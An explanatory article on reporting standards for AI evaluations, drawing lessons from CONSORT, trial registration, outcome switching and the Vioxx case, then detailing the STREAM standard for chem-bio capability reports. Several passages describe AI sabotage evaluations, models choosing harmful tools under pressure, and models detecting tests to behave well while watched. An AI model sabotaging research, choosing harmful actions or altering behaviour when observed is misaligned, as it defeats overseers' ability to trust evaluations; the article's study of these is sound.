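# Reporting Checklists and Standards for AI Evaluation Results

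## What a reporting checklist asks of an AI evaluation

A reporting checklist is a list of the facts that a published study must disclose so that outsiders can judge its conclusions. Medicine has many, and the best known is CONSORT, which covers randomised clinical trials. In AI, the studies are *evaluations*, tests in which someone gives an AI system a question or task and scores the response according to a rule. Developers gather the results in a *model report* (also called a system card or model card), which they publish or file with a regulator, usually around the time they release the model. Outsiders can seldom rerun the tests because they lack the private test questions, the unreleased model version or the money, so what they can conclude depends heavily on what the developer chose to report.

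### From model cards to safety claims

Model reports were originally much shorter. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany any trained model. Their concern was fairness. Commercial face-analysis systems had made systematic errors on groups such as darker-skinned women, and these errors were discovered only after the systems were in use. The template has nine sections, which cover the model's version and intended use, the evaluation data, and results broken down by group. The two sample cards described a smile detector and a toxic-comment classifier. Testers can measure what a smile detector does without special effort to elicit its abilities, and the template has no entry for how much effort they made.

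In 2019, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to complete a checklist with every submission. Its items include the exact number of evaluation runs, an explanation of any excluded data, and clearly defined error bars. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports mixed results. Of the reviewers, 34% found the answers useful for judging a paper. Authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of papers. About 40% of authors reported supplying code at submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers, though some reviewers may have missed the code. The organisers had no conclusive evidence that the conference's reproducibility programme improved the papers.

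By 2025, several leading developers were testing their models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and citing the results in model reports to support claims about risk. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for such tests, found little consistency in the details that developers gave. Missing details can leave readers with no way to check the evidence for a claim that a model is safe to release.

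### The parts of an evaluation

A developer might want to know whether its new model would sabotage AI safety research. To test this, evaluators build a simulated laboratory and ask the model to clean a dataset for an experiment on monitoring AI systems. The software around the model is the *scaffold*, which here includes a system prompt describing the job, a terminal, access to some files, and a notebook that serves as memory. Each run leaves a *trajectory*, the full record of messages, tool calls and any visible reasoning. A *grader*, who may be a person or a second model, reads the trajectory and decides whether it shows sabotage, such as quietly deleting the most important rows.

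An agent's grade can depend on what the grader is shown. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the trajectory from the final state of the environment with a flight-booking example. A grader shown only the closing message would pass an agent that says it has booked the flight, even if the database holds no reservation.

*Elicitation* is the effort evaluators put into bringing out a behaviour through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or extra computing power. For example, evaluators might give the model a debugger and ten attempts at a problem, or train it on similar problems beforehand.

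A *capability* is what a model can do when someone makes it try. A *propensity* is how it tends to behave when it has the ability and the opportunity to behave otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the same distinction. Writing a working software exploit takes a capability, while choosing to use one because the legitimate route is slow shows a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that can assign staff to tasks optimally but does it badly because it favours one gender or age group. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, lists capabilities and propensities separately.

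Finally, an evaluation has a *clean result* if it found no confirmed instance of the behaviour it tested for. By this definition, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, has a clean result for research sabotage. A model grader flagged a small share of trajectories, but human reviewers judged every one to be a false alarm.

### Finding something and finding nothing

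One genuine success is enough to show that a capability exists. If a model breaks into a test server, it can break into that server, and no number of failed attempts will undo the fact. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such a result as a lower bound: the model can do at least this much. The disclosures it needs are few. A reader wants the task, the trajectory, and some assurance that the answer was not in the training data and that no human helped. (How well the skill carries over to real targets is another matter, and a single success leaves it open.)

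A failure is much harder to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, at first exploited only 5% of a class of memory bugs. Then a project called Naptime built a new scaffold, and the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anyone who saw the 5% without a description of the scaffold could easily have blamed the model. Some failures come from the task itself. According to Anthropic, when a frontier model scores zero across many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

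When evaluators measure capabilities, the obvious remedy is to push the model harder. Propensities are harder to measure because pushing can change the behavior they want to observe. If they order the model to sabotage the dataset and it complies, they learn that it can sabotage and that it follows orders, but not whether it would sabotage the dataset unasked. But if they make the situation too bland, they may see no misbehavior from a model that would misbehave under strain.

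Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, show how much a model's behavior depends on the situation. They gave models two tools that could each complete a task, one safe and one harmful, and explicitly warned them about the harmful one. The safe tool then returned errors, and the experimenters added pressure such as deadlines or shortages of resources. Models chose the harmful tool much more often under pressure; Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79.0% of cases. When the experimenters gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, leaving its function and the warnings unchanged, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. These rates come from contrived scenarios in which the safe tool keeps failing, so they are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave in ordinary work. But they are good evidence that a propensity figure means very little without a description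 of the scenarios.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have a formal model that makes the same point precisely. Standard test theory gives the probability that a system succeeds on an item as

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the item's difficulty and $a$ the sharpness of the transition. More ability always helps. For a propensity, too much and too little can both cause failure, so they multiply two such curves:

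$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $A$ is a scaling factor that brings the peak up to 1, and success is likely only when $\theta$ lies between the limits $b_l$ and $b_u$, which differ from item to item. Their example is a system with a bias towards red that must pick the pot holding more money. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue, even a slight bias produces the wrong choice. With $200 in the blue pot, only a strong bias does. A system that always picks correctly on items of the $200 kind may therefore still be fairly biased, and a reader who does not know the sums in the pots cannot tell. Sabotage scenarios also vary in how strong a tendency it takes to trigger the behaviour.

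How much, then, is a clean result worth? *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) asks what we learn when a red team (people hired to attack a system) finds nothing, and answers with Carl Sagan's line that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. As a general rule that is too strong. A search that would probably have found something, and did not, is evidence. If $p$ is the reader's prior probability that the model has the tendency, and $d$ is the chance that the evaluation would have caught it, then after a clean result the probability falls to

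$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 20%, a negative result from an evaluation with a 90% chance of catching the tendency lowers it to about 2%. A negative result from an evaluation with a 10% chance lowers it only to about 18%.

Developers cannot report $d$ directly because nobody knows it. Readers have to estimate it from the scenarios and scaffold (where the evaluators looked), the number of runs (how often), and the elicitation and grading (how well). Readers need these details when an evaluation finds no sabotage, but can mostly do without them when it finds even one instance, because a single trajectory establishes that the behaviour occurs. The run count would then matter only for estimating how frequent it is.

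Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They argue that "honeypots", staged opportunities to do harm apparently unobserved, can reveal misalignment but can never give robust evidence of alignment, because a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave well for its duration. In the terms above, $d$ could be close to zero however many runs the evaluators do. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific assessment, notes that some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour to suit. Because of this objection, good behaviour in a honeypot can't prove alignment, but it can still be weaker evidence if the developer discloses how the evaluators checked whether the model had detected the test.

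### Good reporting and good testing

Imagine two developers, Alder and Birch. Alder's model report contains this passage:

> We observed no sabotage. We ran the 4 May release candidate, using the safeguards it will ship with, 20 times in each of 15 scenarios (300 runs; all prompts are in the appendix). A model grader read every trajectory and flagged five. Two of our staff read those five, plus 60 unflagged ones chosen at random, and found no sabotage. In an earlier check, the grader caught 17 of 20 sabotaged trajectories that we had written.

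Birch's contains this one:

> We tested the model extensively for sabotage. No sabotage was observed.

The conclusion is worded identically, but a reader of Alder's passage can check whether the 4 May version is the one that customers received, see that the grader missed three of 20 planted cases, and open the appendix. Suppose the appendix shows that in 12 of the 15 scenarios the model reads in its system prompt that a supervisor reviews every change. Alder's test would then be poor, because it would mostly measure how the model behaves when watched. The reader could learn this only because Alder reported the test fully.

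Birch may have done 5,000 runs in a faithful copy of its own codebase and had experts read every trajectory. Its staff would then have good grounds for confidence, but readers would not, because Birch's passage doesn't report these details. A reviewer using a checklist would notice the omissions immediately and would find that Alder's passage satisfies every item.

Reporting quality and evaluation quality need separate judgements. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute copy of the EU Code describes evaluation quality in terms of internal validity (whether the results are accurate in the test setting), external validity (whether they are a fair guide to behaviour outside it) and reproducibility. STREAM covers only reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues state that it does not assess the underlying evaluations or the conclusions developers draw from them.

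Evidence from other fields suggests that a sparse report does not necessarily mean a weak test. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers, in which 63.5% of the results could be reproduced. The figure was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who knew their work was sound may have been more willing to help, which would inflate the gap. Still, Pineau and colleagues ask, based on these numbers, whether machine learning has a reproduction problem or a reporting problem.

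Medicine offers a more direct comparison in *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (2004). Soares, Daniels and colleagues compared published papers on trials by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a cancer research network, with the group's own records. In roughly three quarters of the trials, the researchers had decided in advance what risk of a false positive or a false negative to accept, but only 10% of the papers reported it. The methods were often better than the papers showed, which Soares and colleagues could tell because they had the trial records. Readers of a public model report usually can't make this check because they have only the report.

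## Clinical trials: CONSORT 2025 and trial registration

Most readers of clinical trials, like most readers of model reports, see only what was published. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to a treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, so that a later difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment. That inference depends on details that authors can easily leave out, such as whether the doctor enrolling patients could guess which group the next one would join. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a list of these details, with a diagram that accounts for every participant.

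CONSORT was first published in 1996 and grew out of two 1994 efforts to standardise trial reports. It was revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. Since 2001, a companion document has given the reasons for each checklist item, with examples of good reporting. A related guideline, SPIRIT, has covered trial protocols (the plans researchers write before a trial starts) since 2013.

Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe in *CONSORT 2025 statement* how they updated the 2010 checklist. They searched the literature for suggested changes and put the candidates to a Delphi survey, in which the same people rate proposals over several rounds. The first round had 317 participants, and 290 answered the third. Nearly two thirds of participants were statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists, and 17 were patient representatives. Thirty invited experts then discussed the results over two days in March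 2023. The organisers polled them where opinions differed, but the polls were advisory and had no formal threshold for agreement. A small executive group settled the wording. The checklist is therefore based on expert judgement and wide consultation, not on measurements of which omissions mislead readers most.

Like STREAM, CONSORT covers only reporting, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using it to grade trials. For example, a report on a trial without *blinding* (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment) can satisfy item 20a by stating that there was none.

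### The thirty items

The checklist follows the order of a journal article. Item 1 covers the title and abstract. Items 2 to 5 form a new section on open science, covering registration, the protocol, data sharing, and funding and conflicts of interest. Items 6 and 7 cover the introduction, where authors must state their objectives for both benefits and harms. Items 8 to 21 cover the methods, including who could take part, what each group was meant to receive, how the researchers chose the sample size, how the random allocation worked, and which statistics they used. Items 22 to 28 cover the results, and items 29 and 30 cover the discussion.

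An *outcome* is something the researchers measure to judge the treatment. The *primary* outcome is the one they have chosen as the basis for the main conclusion, and the others are secondary. Item 14 requires each outcome to be defined precisely. "Blood pressure" is not enough, because it could mean the final reading or the change since the start, reported as the group's average or as the share of people below some limit, and measured at six weeks or at twelve. Those three choices alone give eight possible outcomes, and one of them may look good by luck.

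These are the items that bear most on whether a reader can trust a conclusion:

| Item | What the authors must report |
|---|---|
| 2 | The trial registry, the trial's number in it and the date of registration |
| 3 | Where to find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan |
| 10 | Important changes after the trial began, including outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified, with reasons |
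| 15 | How the researchers defined harms and how they looked for them |
| 21d and 28 | Any additional analyses, separating those planned in advance (prespecified) from those added later (post hoc) |
| 22a and 22b | For each group, how many people joined, received the treatment and entered the main analysis, with losses, exclusions and reasons |
| 27 | All harms or unintended events in each group |
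| 30 | Limitations, including bias, imprecision, how far the results generalise and, where relevant, the number of analyses |

The 2025 edition also has separate items for the treatment as planned (item 13) and as delivered (item 24a). The new item should let readers find out, for example, if most people in a trial of daily exercise worked out only twice a week, in which case the trial did not really test daily exercise.

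### Counting everyone who started

The CONSORT flow diagram uses boxes to track participants through enrolment, allocation, follow-up and analysis. For example, researchers testing a new tablet for joint pain might assess 620 people, exclude 150 who do not meet the entry criteria, and lose 70 who decline. They would then randomly assign the remaining 400 to two equal groups.

| | Tablet | Placebo |
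|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 200 | 200 |
| Never took the treatment | 6 | 4 |
| Left before the final visit | 44 | 6 |
| Analysed | 150 | 190 |
| Improved | 90 | 95 |

A paper without the diagram might state only that 60% of patients improved on the tablet, against 50% on placebo. Both percentages are correct, but they leave out 50 people from the tablet group and 10 from the placebo group. If nobody who dropped out improved, the true rates are 90 out of 200 (45%) and 95 out of 200 (47.5%), and the tablet did slightly worse. If all of them improved, the rates are 70% and 52.5%. With so many people missing from the tablet group, the trial can't show which treatment was better, and a reader needs the top row of the table to see that.

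The reasons for leaving matter too. If 30 of the 44 left because the tablet gave them stomach pain, a tally of side effects among the 150 who finished would miss most of the people it hurt. Item 22b therefore requires reasons for losses, while items 21b and 21c require authors to define who is in each analysis and how they handled missing data. (In an AI evaluation, the missing patients would be runs that crashed or that the evaluators discarded.)

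Many trial reports omit the CONSORT flow diagram. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* cites a count from 2009, thirteen years after the first edition of CONSORT, in which 263 of 469 trial reports (56%) included one.

### Does the checklist change what authors write?

The evidence usually cited in CONSORT's favour is a Cochrane review, one of a series of systematic reviews of medical research. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, who summarise it in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (2012), collected 50 earlier evaluations covering 16,604 trials. They mainly compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, on 27 measures of how completely trials were reported.

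Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 comparisons, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the reviewers' strict 1% level. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe how the researchers concealed upcoming assignments (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61), and about 1.6 times as likely to explain the sample size or how they generated the random sequence. The ratio for describing the treatments themselves was 1.0, meaning no difference. Hopewell and colleagues repeat the figure of 25 in the 2025 statement without mentioning that most of the differences were not significant, though they concede that nobody can prove a causal effect.

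The concession is necessary because none of the evaluations assigned journals at random. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors or attract better-organised research teams. Endorsement could mean as little as a recommendation in the instructions to authors, and Turner and colleagues could not determine whether editors checked that anyone followed it. Weak enforcement may therefore have hidden a larger benefit. The reviewers also had an interest in the result. They declare that three of the five lead the CONSORT group and a fourth is on its research staff.

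At least one randomised trial has tested whether a tailored CONSORT checklist improves reporting, and it found no clear benefit. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, worked with 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require authors to submit a completed checklist. Editors requesting revisions also sent authors to a website that randomly assigned each manuscript either to a checklist tailored to its type of trial or to a tool that only drew the flow diagram. Assessors who did not know the assignments then scored the revised papers on important items that authors often report badly.

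Authors with the tailored checklist reported 51% of the items and the others 47%, a difference of 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 10). The researchers had hoped for 15 points, which lies outside the interval, so an effect that large is unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible. The study was also less precise than planned because, as its flow diagram shows, the researchers had to exclude 127 of the 324 manuscripts, mainly for not reporting randomised trials.

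This is weaker evidence against checklists than it may seem. Authors in both groups were writing for journals that already recommended CONSORT, and they received the tool after the trial was over and the paper mostly written. At that stage a checklist can prompt an author to mention something, but it can't supply information that nobody recorded. Still, the result should lower expectations of what a form at the end of the process will do. In their manuscript of the 2025 statement, though not in the *PLOS Medicine* version, Hopewell and colleagues also raise the possibility that authors are covering more items just to satisfy the requirement, without giving readers more faithful or useful information.

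### Registration and switched outcomes

Even a fully completed checklist leaves the reader taking the authors' word for what they planned. If a paper names blood pressure as the primary outcome, nothing in the paper itself proves that the researchers chose it before they saw the data. Suppose that a treatment does nothing, and that they test 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks significant is

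$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Outcomes in real trials tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure, but a team that can choose its primary outcome after seeing the results still has a good chance of finding a positive result to report.

*Preregistration* removes much of this freedom. Researchers file a dated record of their hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis with a third party before the results are known. For trials, the third party is a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which was created under a 1997 US law. A registry also lets people notice trials whose results never appear.

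Trial registration became common after journal editors required it. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that it would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first participant. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that registrations then rose substantially, although coverage is still incomplete. In a 2019 survey of surgical journals that publish randomised trials, 53 of 82 required registration in advance.

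Registry entries are short and often vague about the analysis, so item 3 also calls for access to the full protocol and the statistical analysis plan. The trial's steering committee should sign the protocol before any participant is assigned to a group, and sign the analysis plan before the dataset is closed. Researchers may still change their plans afterwards, for example because a measuring device proves unreliable or new evidence makes another outcome more important. Item 10 allows such changes if the researchers declare them and give reasons.

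Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, show what may have happened when this freedom went away. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones were.

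Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim, and their comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000, because registration and date coincide perfectly. Placebo comparisons were about as common in both periods, so they ruled out one alternative explanation, that later trials more often tested treatments against active drugs. But ordinary cardiac care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials.

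The paper also reports a finding that is harder to dismiss. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared primary outcome. If those 12 teams hadn't declared a primary outcome in advance, they could have presented their trials as successes. This doesn't show that earlier teams did so, only that they had ample opportunity.

Registration helps only if someone compares the registry entry with the paper, and journals often didn't. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five endorsed CONSORT. For each of the 67 trials, the team listed the outcomes in the protocol dated before the trial began, or in the registry entry if there was no such protocol, and looked for each one in the published report.

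Authors correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that they were new. Dropping, demoting or adding outcomes without telling the reader is called *outcome switching*. Goldacre and colleagues counted a declared change as correct reporting, but authors declared only 14% of the new outcomes. The researchers found discrepancies that needed a correction in 58 of the 67 trials (87%).

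The team wrote to the journals about all 58. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, while the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* accepted all of theirs, at least online. Some editors defended practices that CONSORT rules out. Those at *Annals*, for instance, suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

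The figure of 87% overstates how often readers were seriously misled. It includes trials whose worst discrepancy was a missing secondary outcome, and the team did not judge whether discrepancies altered the conclusions. Reports of 13 trials (19%) omitted a primary outcome altogether. Only 29 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so for the rest the team relied on registry entries, which some editors considered less reliable. However, an earlier systematic review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that outcome switching favoured significant results in half of the trials where researchers could assess its effect.

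Compliance was poor even at journals with ample resources to enforce the rules. COMPare could check the 67 papers only because the trials had left dated records outside the authors' control.

### What "no adverse events" leaves open

Researchers usually design a trial around a specific benefit, choosing an instrument to measure it and recruiting enough people to detect it. They take less care over harms, even though harms are harder to find. Nobody knows in advance everything that might go wrong, and the worst harms may be rare. A 2004 extension to CONSORT covered harms, and *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) replaced it. The 2025 checklist includes much of the new version.

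The extension distinguishes two ways of assessing harms. In a *systematic* assessment, researchers measure the same thing in every participant, with a defined instrument at fixed times. For insomnia, the report should give the definition, the questionnaire, how the scores were summarised, and the dates. In a *non-systematic* assessment, researchers record whatever participants happen to mention. This can catch harms that nobody expected and no questionnaire covers, but it misses those that participants forget, find embarrassing or don't connect with the drug. The wording of a question can also change the result, since "Have you experienced anything abnormal since the last visit?" will draw different answers than a list of named symptoms would.

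Two trials of a sleeping tablet, with 100 patients each, could both accurately report "no adverse events" after looking for them in different ways. In the first, a nurse sees each patient once, after a week, and writes down any complaints. In the second, every patient fills in a weekly questionnaire on dizziness, falls and memory for three months. The second trial provides decent evidence that the tablet does not commonly cause falls, while the first provides hardly any evidence of safety. Neither is large enough to rule out a harm that affects one patient in a thousand. The strength of a clean result in an AI evaluation likewise depends on how thoroughly the evaluators looked for problems.

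Checking for a harm at the wrong time can make the check worthless. Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can set off an immune reaction that causes them. The reaction appears 5 to 14 days after treatment starts, but Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial in which the researchers checked for it on days 1 to 5 after surgery. A later systematic review excluded the trial because the reaction would not have had time to develop. Readers could spot this problem only because the trial report gave the days.

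Item 15 of the main checklist now requires authors to report how they defined and assessed harms, and whether they did so systematically. The 2022 extension goes further in three new items. Authors should describe how they identified outcomes that were not prespecified (6c), justify any outcome they measured but left out and say where the data are (17a2), and report zero events explicitly if they observed no harms (17c). Item 17c is useful because if a paper doesn't mention harms, readers can't tell whether there were none, whether nobody looked, or whether the authors had no room to report them. The 30-item 2025 checklist has no separate item for zero events.

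Junqueira and colleagues also object to common ways of leaving harms out of trial reports. Authors often list only harms that affected at least 5% of participants, a cut-off they may have picked after seeing the data. Others report only the events they attribute to the treatment. That judgement is difficult, and it can be biased if the person making it knows who took the drug, so authors should report who made it and how. The guideline also advises against the word "safe", which can suggest that a treatment causes no harm when the authors only mean that they consider the harm acceptable.

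Compliance with the harms extension has been worse than with the main checklist. Junqueira and colleagues looked at 13 reviews covering 522 trials and found that, depending on the item, between 9% and 69% of trials met the 2004 recommendations. Reporting had improved only slightly since the extension appeared. Later checks against the 2022 version also found poor reporting. In *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty*, 14 of 58 trials of nose surgery (24%) adequately defined their outcomes for both benefits and harms. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* covers eight trials, which met a median of 50% of the applicable items. Most of those eight came out before the 2022 version, so the low score reflects incomplete reporting rather than failure to follow the guidance.

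### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx from 1999, is the best-known case of readers not getting data on a drug's harms. Journal Watch reported that Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it for over 18 months than among those on placebo.

Two earlier trials had tested the drug against Alzheimer's disease. The published papers included figures on deaths but no statistical analysis of them, and their authors concluded that the drug was "well tolerated". Merck's own pooled analysis of the two trials, from April 2001, showed a significant increase in mortality. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, which draws on documents released in litigation, the company neither published this analysis promptly nor disclosed it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

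The more famous omission was in VIGOR, a trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in people with rheumatoid arthritis. It mainly compared damage to the stomach and gut, but the researchers also tracked heart attacks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Five years later, the journal's editors wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that three heart attacks were missing, all of them in the Vioxx group.

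Restoring the three missing heart attacks raised the count on Vioxx from 17 to 20, against 4 on naproxen, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.0. The paper had therefore not concealed the overall excess, though it gave percentages without the counts and presented the difference as a benefit of naproxen. The omission had a greater effect on the conclusion that the extra risk was confined to people with a medical reason to take aspirin for their hearts. All three missing patients belonged to the large majority without such a reason, so leaving them out supported that conclusion, which the editors called misleading.

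Merck replied, in a statement quoted by the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, that the three heart attacks had occurred after a prespecified cut-off date and so did not belong in the primary analysis. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006), a company representative, later rejected any suggestion of impropriety as "simply false". A prespecified cut-off is a sound reason to leave late events out of the primary analysis, but a poor reason to leave them out of the paper, since the authors could have listed them separately with their dates. An internal memo shows that at least two of the authors knew of the heart attacks four and a half months before publication.

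The editors learned of the missing events in 2001, when the FDA released updated data, and assumed the events had come too late to be included in the article. They changed their minds only when lawyers suing Merck obtained the memo by subpoena. A reader could not have discovered from the article, even with a checklist, that three patients were missing from the count.

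## STREAM: a 2025 standard for dangerous-capability results

McCaslin and colleagues point to Vioxx and Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests to explain why AI developers need a reporting standard. In August 2025 they published STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers may cite low scores on these tests as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so readers of their reports face much the same problem as readers of a trial that reports no adverse events.

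The eight authors included two each from METR, which evaluates AI models, SecureBio, which writes biology tests for them, and GovAI, an AI policy research institute. Another worked at Stanford, and the lead author was independent. None listed an AI developer as their employer, though the 23 outside experts they consulted included people from leading AI companies as well as from government, universities and civil society.

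The three lead authors each wrote a draft that built on a 2024 checklist by one of their co-authors, then merged the drafts. To see whether different readers would reach similar verdicts, they had five people score two model reports, and then clarified the wording. They give no figure for how closely the five agreed, although STREAM requires such a figure from developers who use human graders.

STREAM applies only to *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It doesn't fully cover red-teaming or *uplift studies*, in which people attempt a task with or without a model's help. An appendix offers preliminary advice on uplift studies.

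It also applies to one document at a time. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives human scores but the developer's model report doesn't repeat them, the report gets no credit for them. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find all the evidence in one place. A low mark may therefore mean just that the missing detail was published elsewhere.

### The 28 criteria

| Group | Criteria | What the developer must report |
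|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and the threat that the test concerns; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability; an example question and answer |
| 2. Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; the source of the answer key and any checks on it; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed; for a model grader, which model it was, its instructions and any check on its grades |
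| 3. Model elicitation | 3 | The model version; the active safeguards and any attempts to get round them; the prompts, tools, scaffold and computing limits |
| 4. Model performance | 3 | Summary scores; their uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| 5. Baseline performance | 5 | With a human comparison, who took part, how they scored and under what conditions; without one, the reason and an alternative comparison |
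| 6. Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusions and the evidence for them; what evidence would have changed them; expected near-term improvement; the time staff had to consider the results before release; notable disagreements |

The threat criteria connect a score to a particular danger. In the paper's sample answer, the developer worries about a small group with at most an undergraduate science education and about $15,000 to spend. The developer assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for such people, so it tests whether the model can troubleshoot experiments.

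Six of the nine criteria on test construction concern grading, because open-ended answers need a grader and graders make mistakes. A model grader may, for example, favour answers from its own model family. In the sample answer on this point, three microbiologists regraded a random tenth of the responses (192 of 1,920), and their grades correlated with the model's at about 0.8 on average.

The elicitation criteria cover safeguards because a model can score badly by refusing to answer, and readers could mistake the refusals for ignorance. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, a model report from April 2025, describes a test with long questions about biological threats. The versions intended for release refused everything to do with operational planning. OpenAI also tested "helpful-only" versions, trained to respond even to unsafe requests, and these scored above 20% in every category.

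McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and maximum scores to be the most useful performance figures in most cases. The maximum matters because a single dangerous answer can do harm even if the typical answer is useless. Scores also need a comparison, usually with human experts, who must have enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard. Otherwise the experts will score too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

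The interpretation criteria apply to the model report as a whole. A developer must state its conclusion about risk and describe the results that would have led to a higher rating. In the sample answer, the developer had told the UK and US government institutes before testing that it would raise the rating if at least three of five conditions held, one of which was a score above the human expert average on two or more benchmarks. The developer must also state how long its staff had to consider the results, because staff had only hours or days before some past releases.

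### Ruling out a capability

Each criterion has a *minimum* and a *full credit* level. A report scores 0 on a criterion if any of the minimum information is missing, 0.5 if all of it is present, and 1 if the report also contains all or most of the full-credit information. McCaslin and colleagues consider that a report with less than full marks on any criterion doesn't give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the evaluations.

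Criterion 1(ii), on which scores would show that a model has or lacks a capability, is the one closest to a clean result. Suppose a developer writes only this:

> The model scored 52% on our laboratory troubleshooting test.

That scores 0, because readers can't tell whether 52% is reassuring. Adding a sentence would raise it to 0.5:

> A low score on this test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills.

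For full credit, the developer has to state the score below which it would rule out the capability, explain why, and say when it chose that threshold. In the paper's sample answer, the developer had preregistered a threshold of 60% with an outside party. Science undergraduates score 60% on the test, and multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real experiments, so a model that does worse than the undergraduates almost certainly lacks the expert skill. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and would call for further testing. The developer also admits that about 30% of the questions cover a narrow set of techniques that most misuse would probably not need.

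The formula for clean results follows the same logic. By setting a rule-out threshold, a developer claims that $d$, the chance that the test would have detected the capability, is close to 1. In this example, the claim is that a model with expert skills would almost never score below 60%.

The claim holds only if the developer got the model to perform as well as it can. In another of the paper's sample answers, an imaginary model called Apex 2.7 averages 47.3% under standard conditions, with a best run of 68.8%. With extra scaffolding, a larger computing budget and the best of five attempts, its average rises to 63.7%. If the 60% threshold applied to that test, the standard average would rule the capability out, but the best run and the average from the stronger set-up would not. Criterion 1(ii) doesn't require the developer to specify which of these figures the threshold applies to, so a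 developer could leave this open and choose after seeing the results.

### Hazardous details and attestation

Publishing every detail of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon, and explaining exactly how evaluators got past a model's safeguards could help others get past them too. STREAM has two ways of dealing with this, the simpler of which is redaction. The paper includes a sample question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and most of the answer blacked out. Readers can still see that the task requires a detailed protocol with several parts, and that about 600 words of steps are missing. A note gives the question's difficulty as the 54th percentile of the test.

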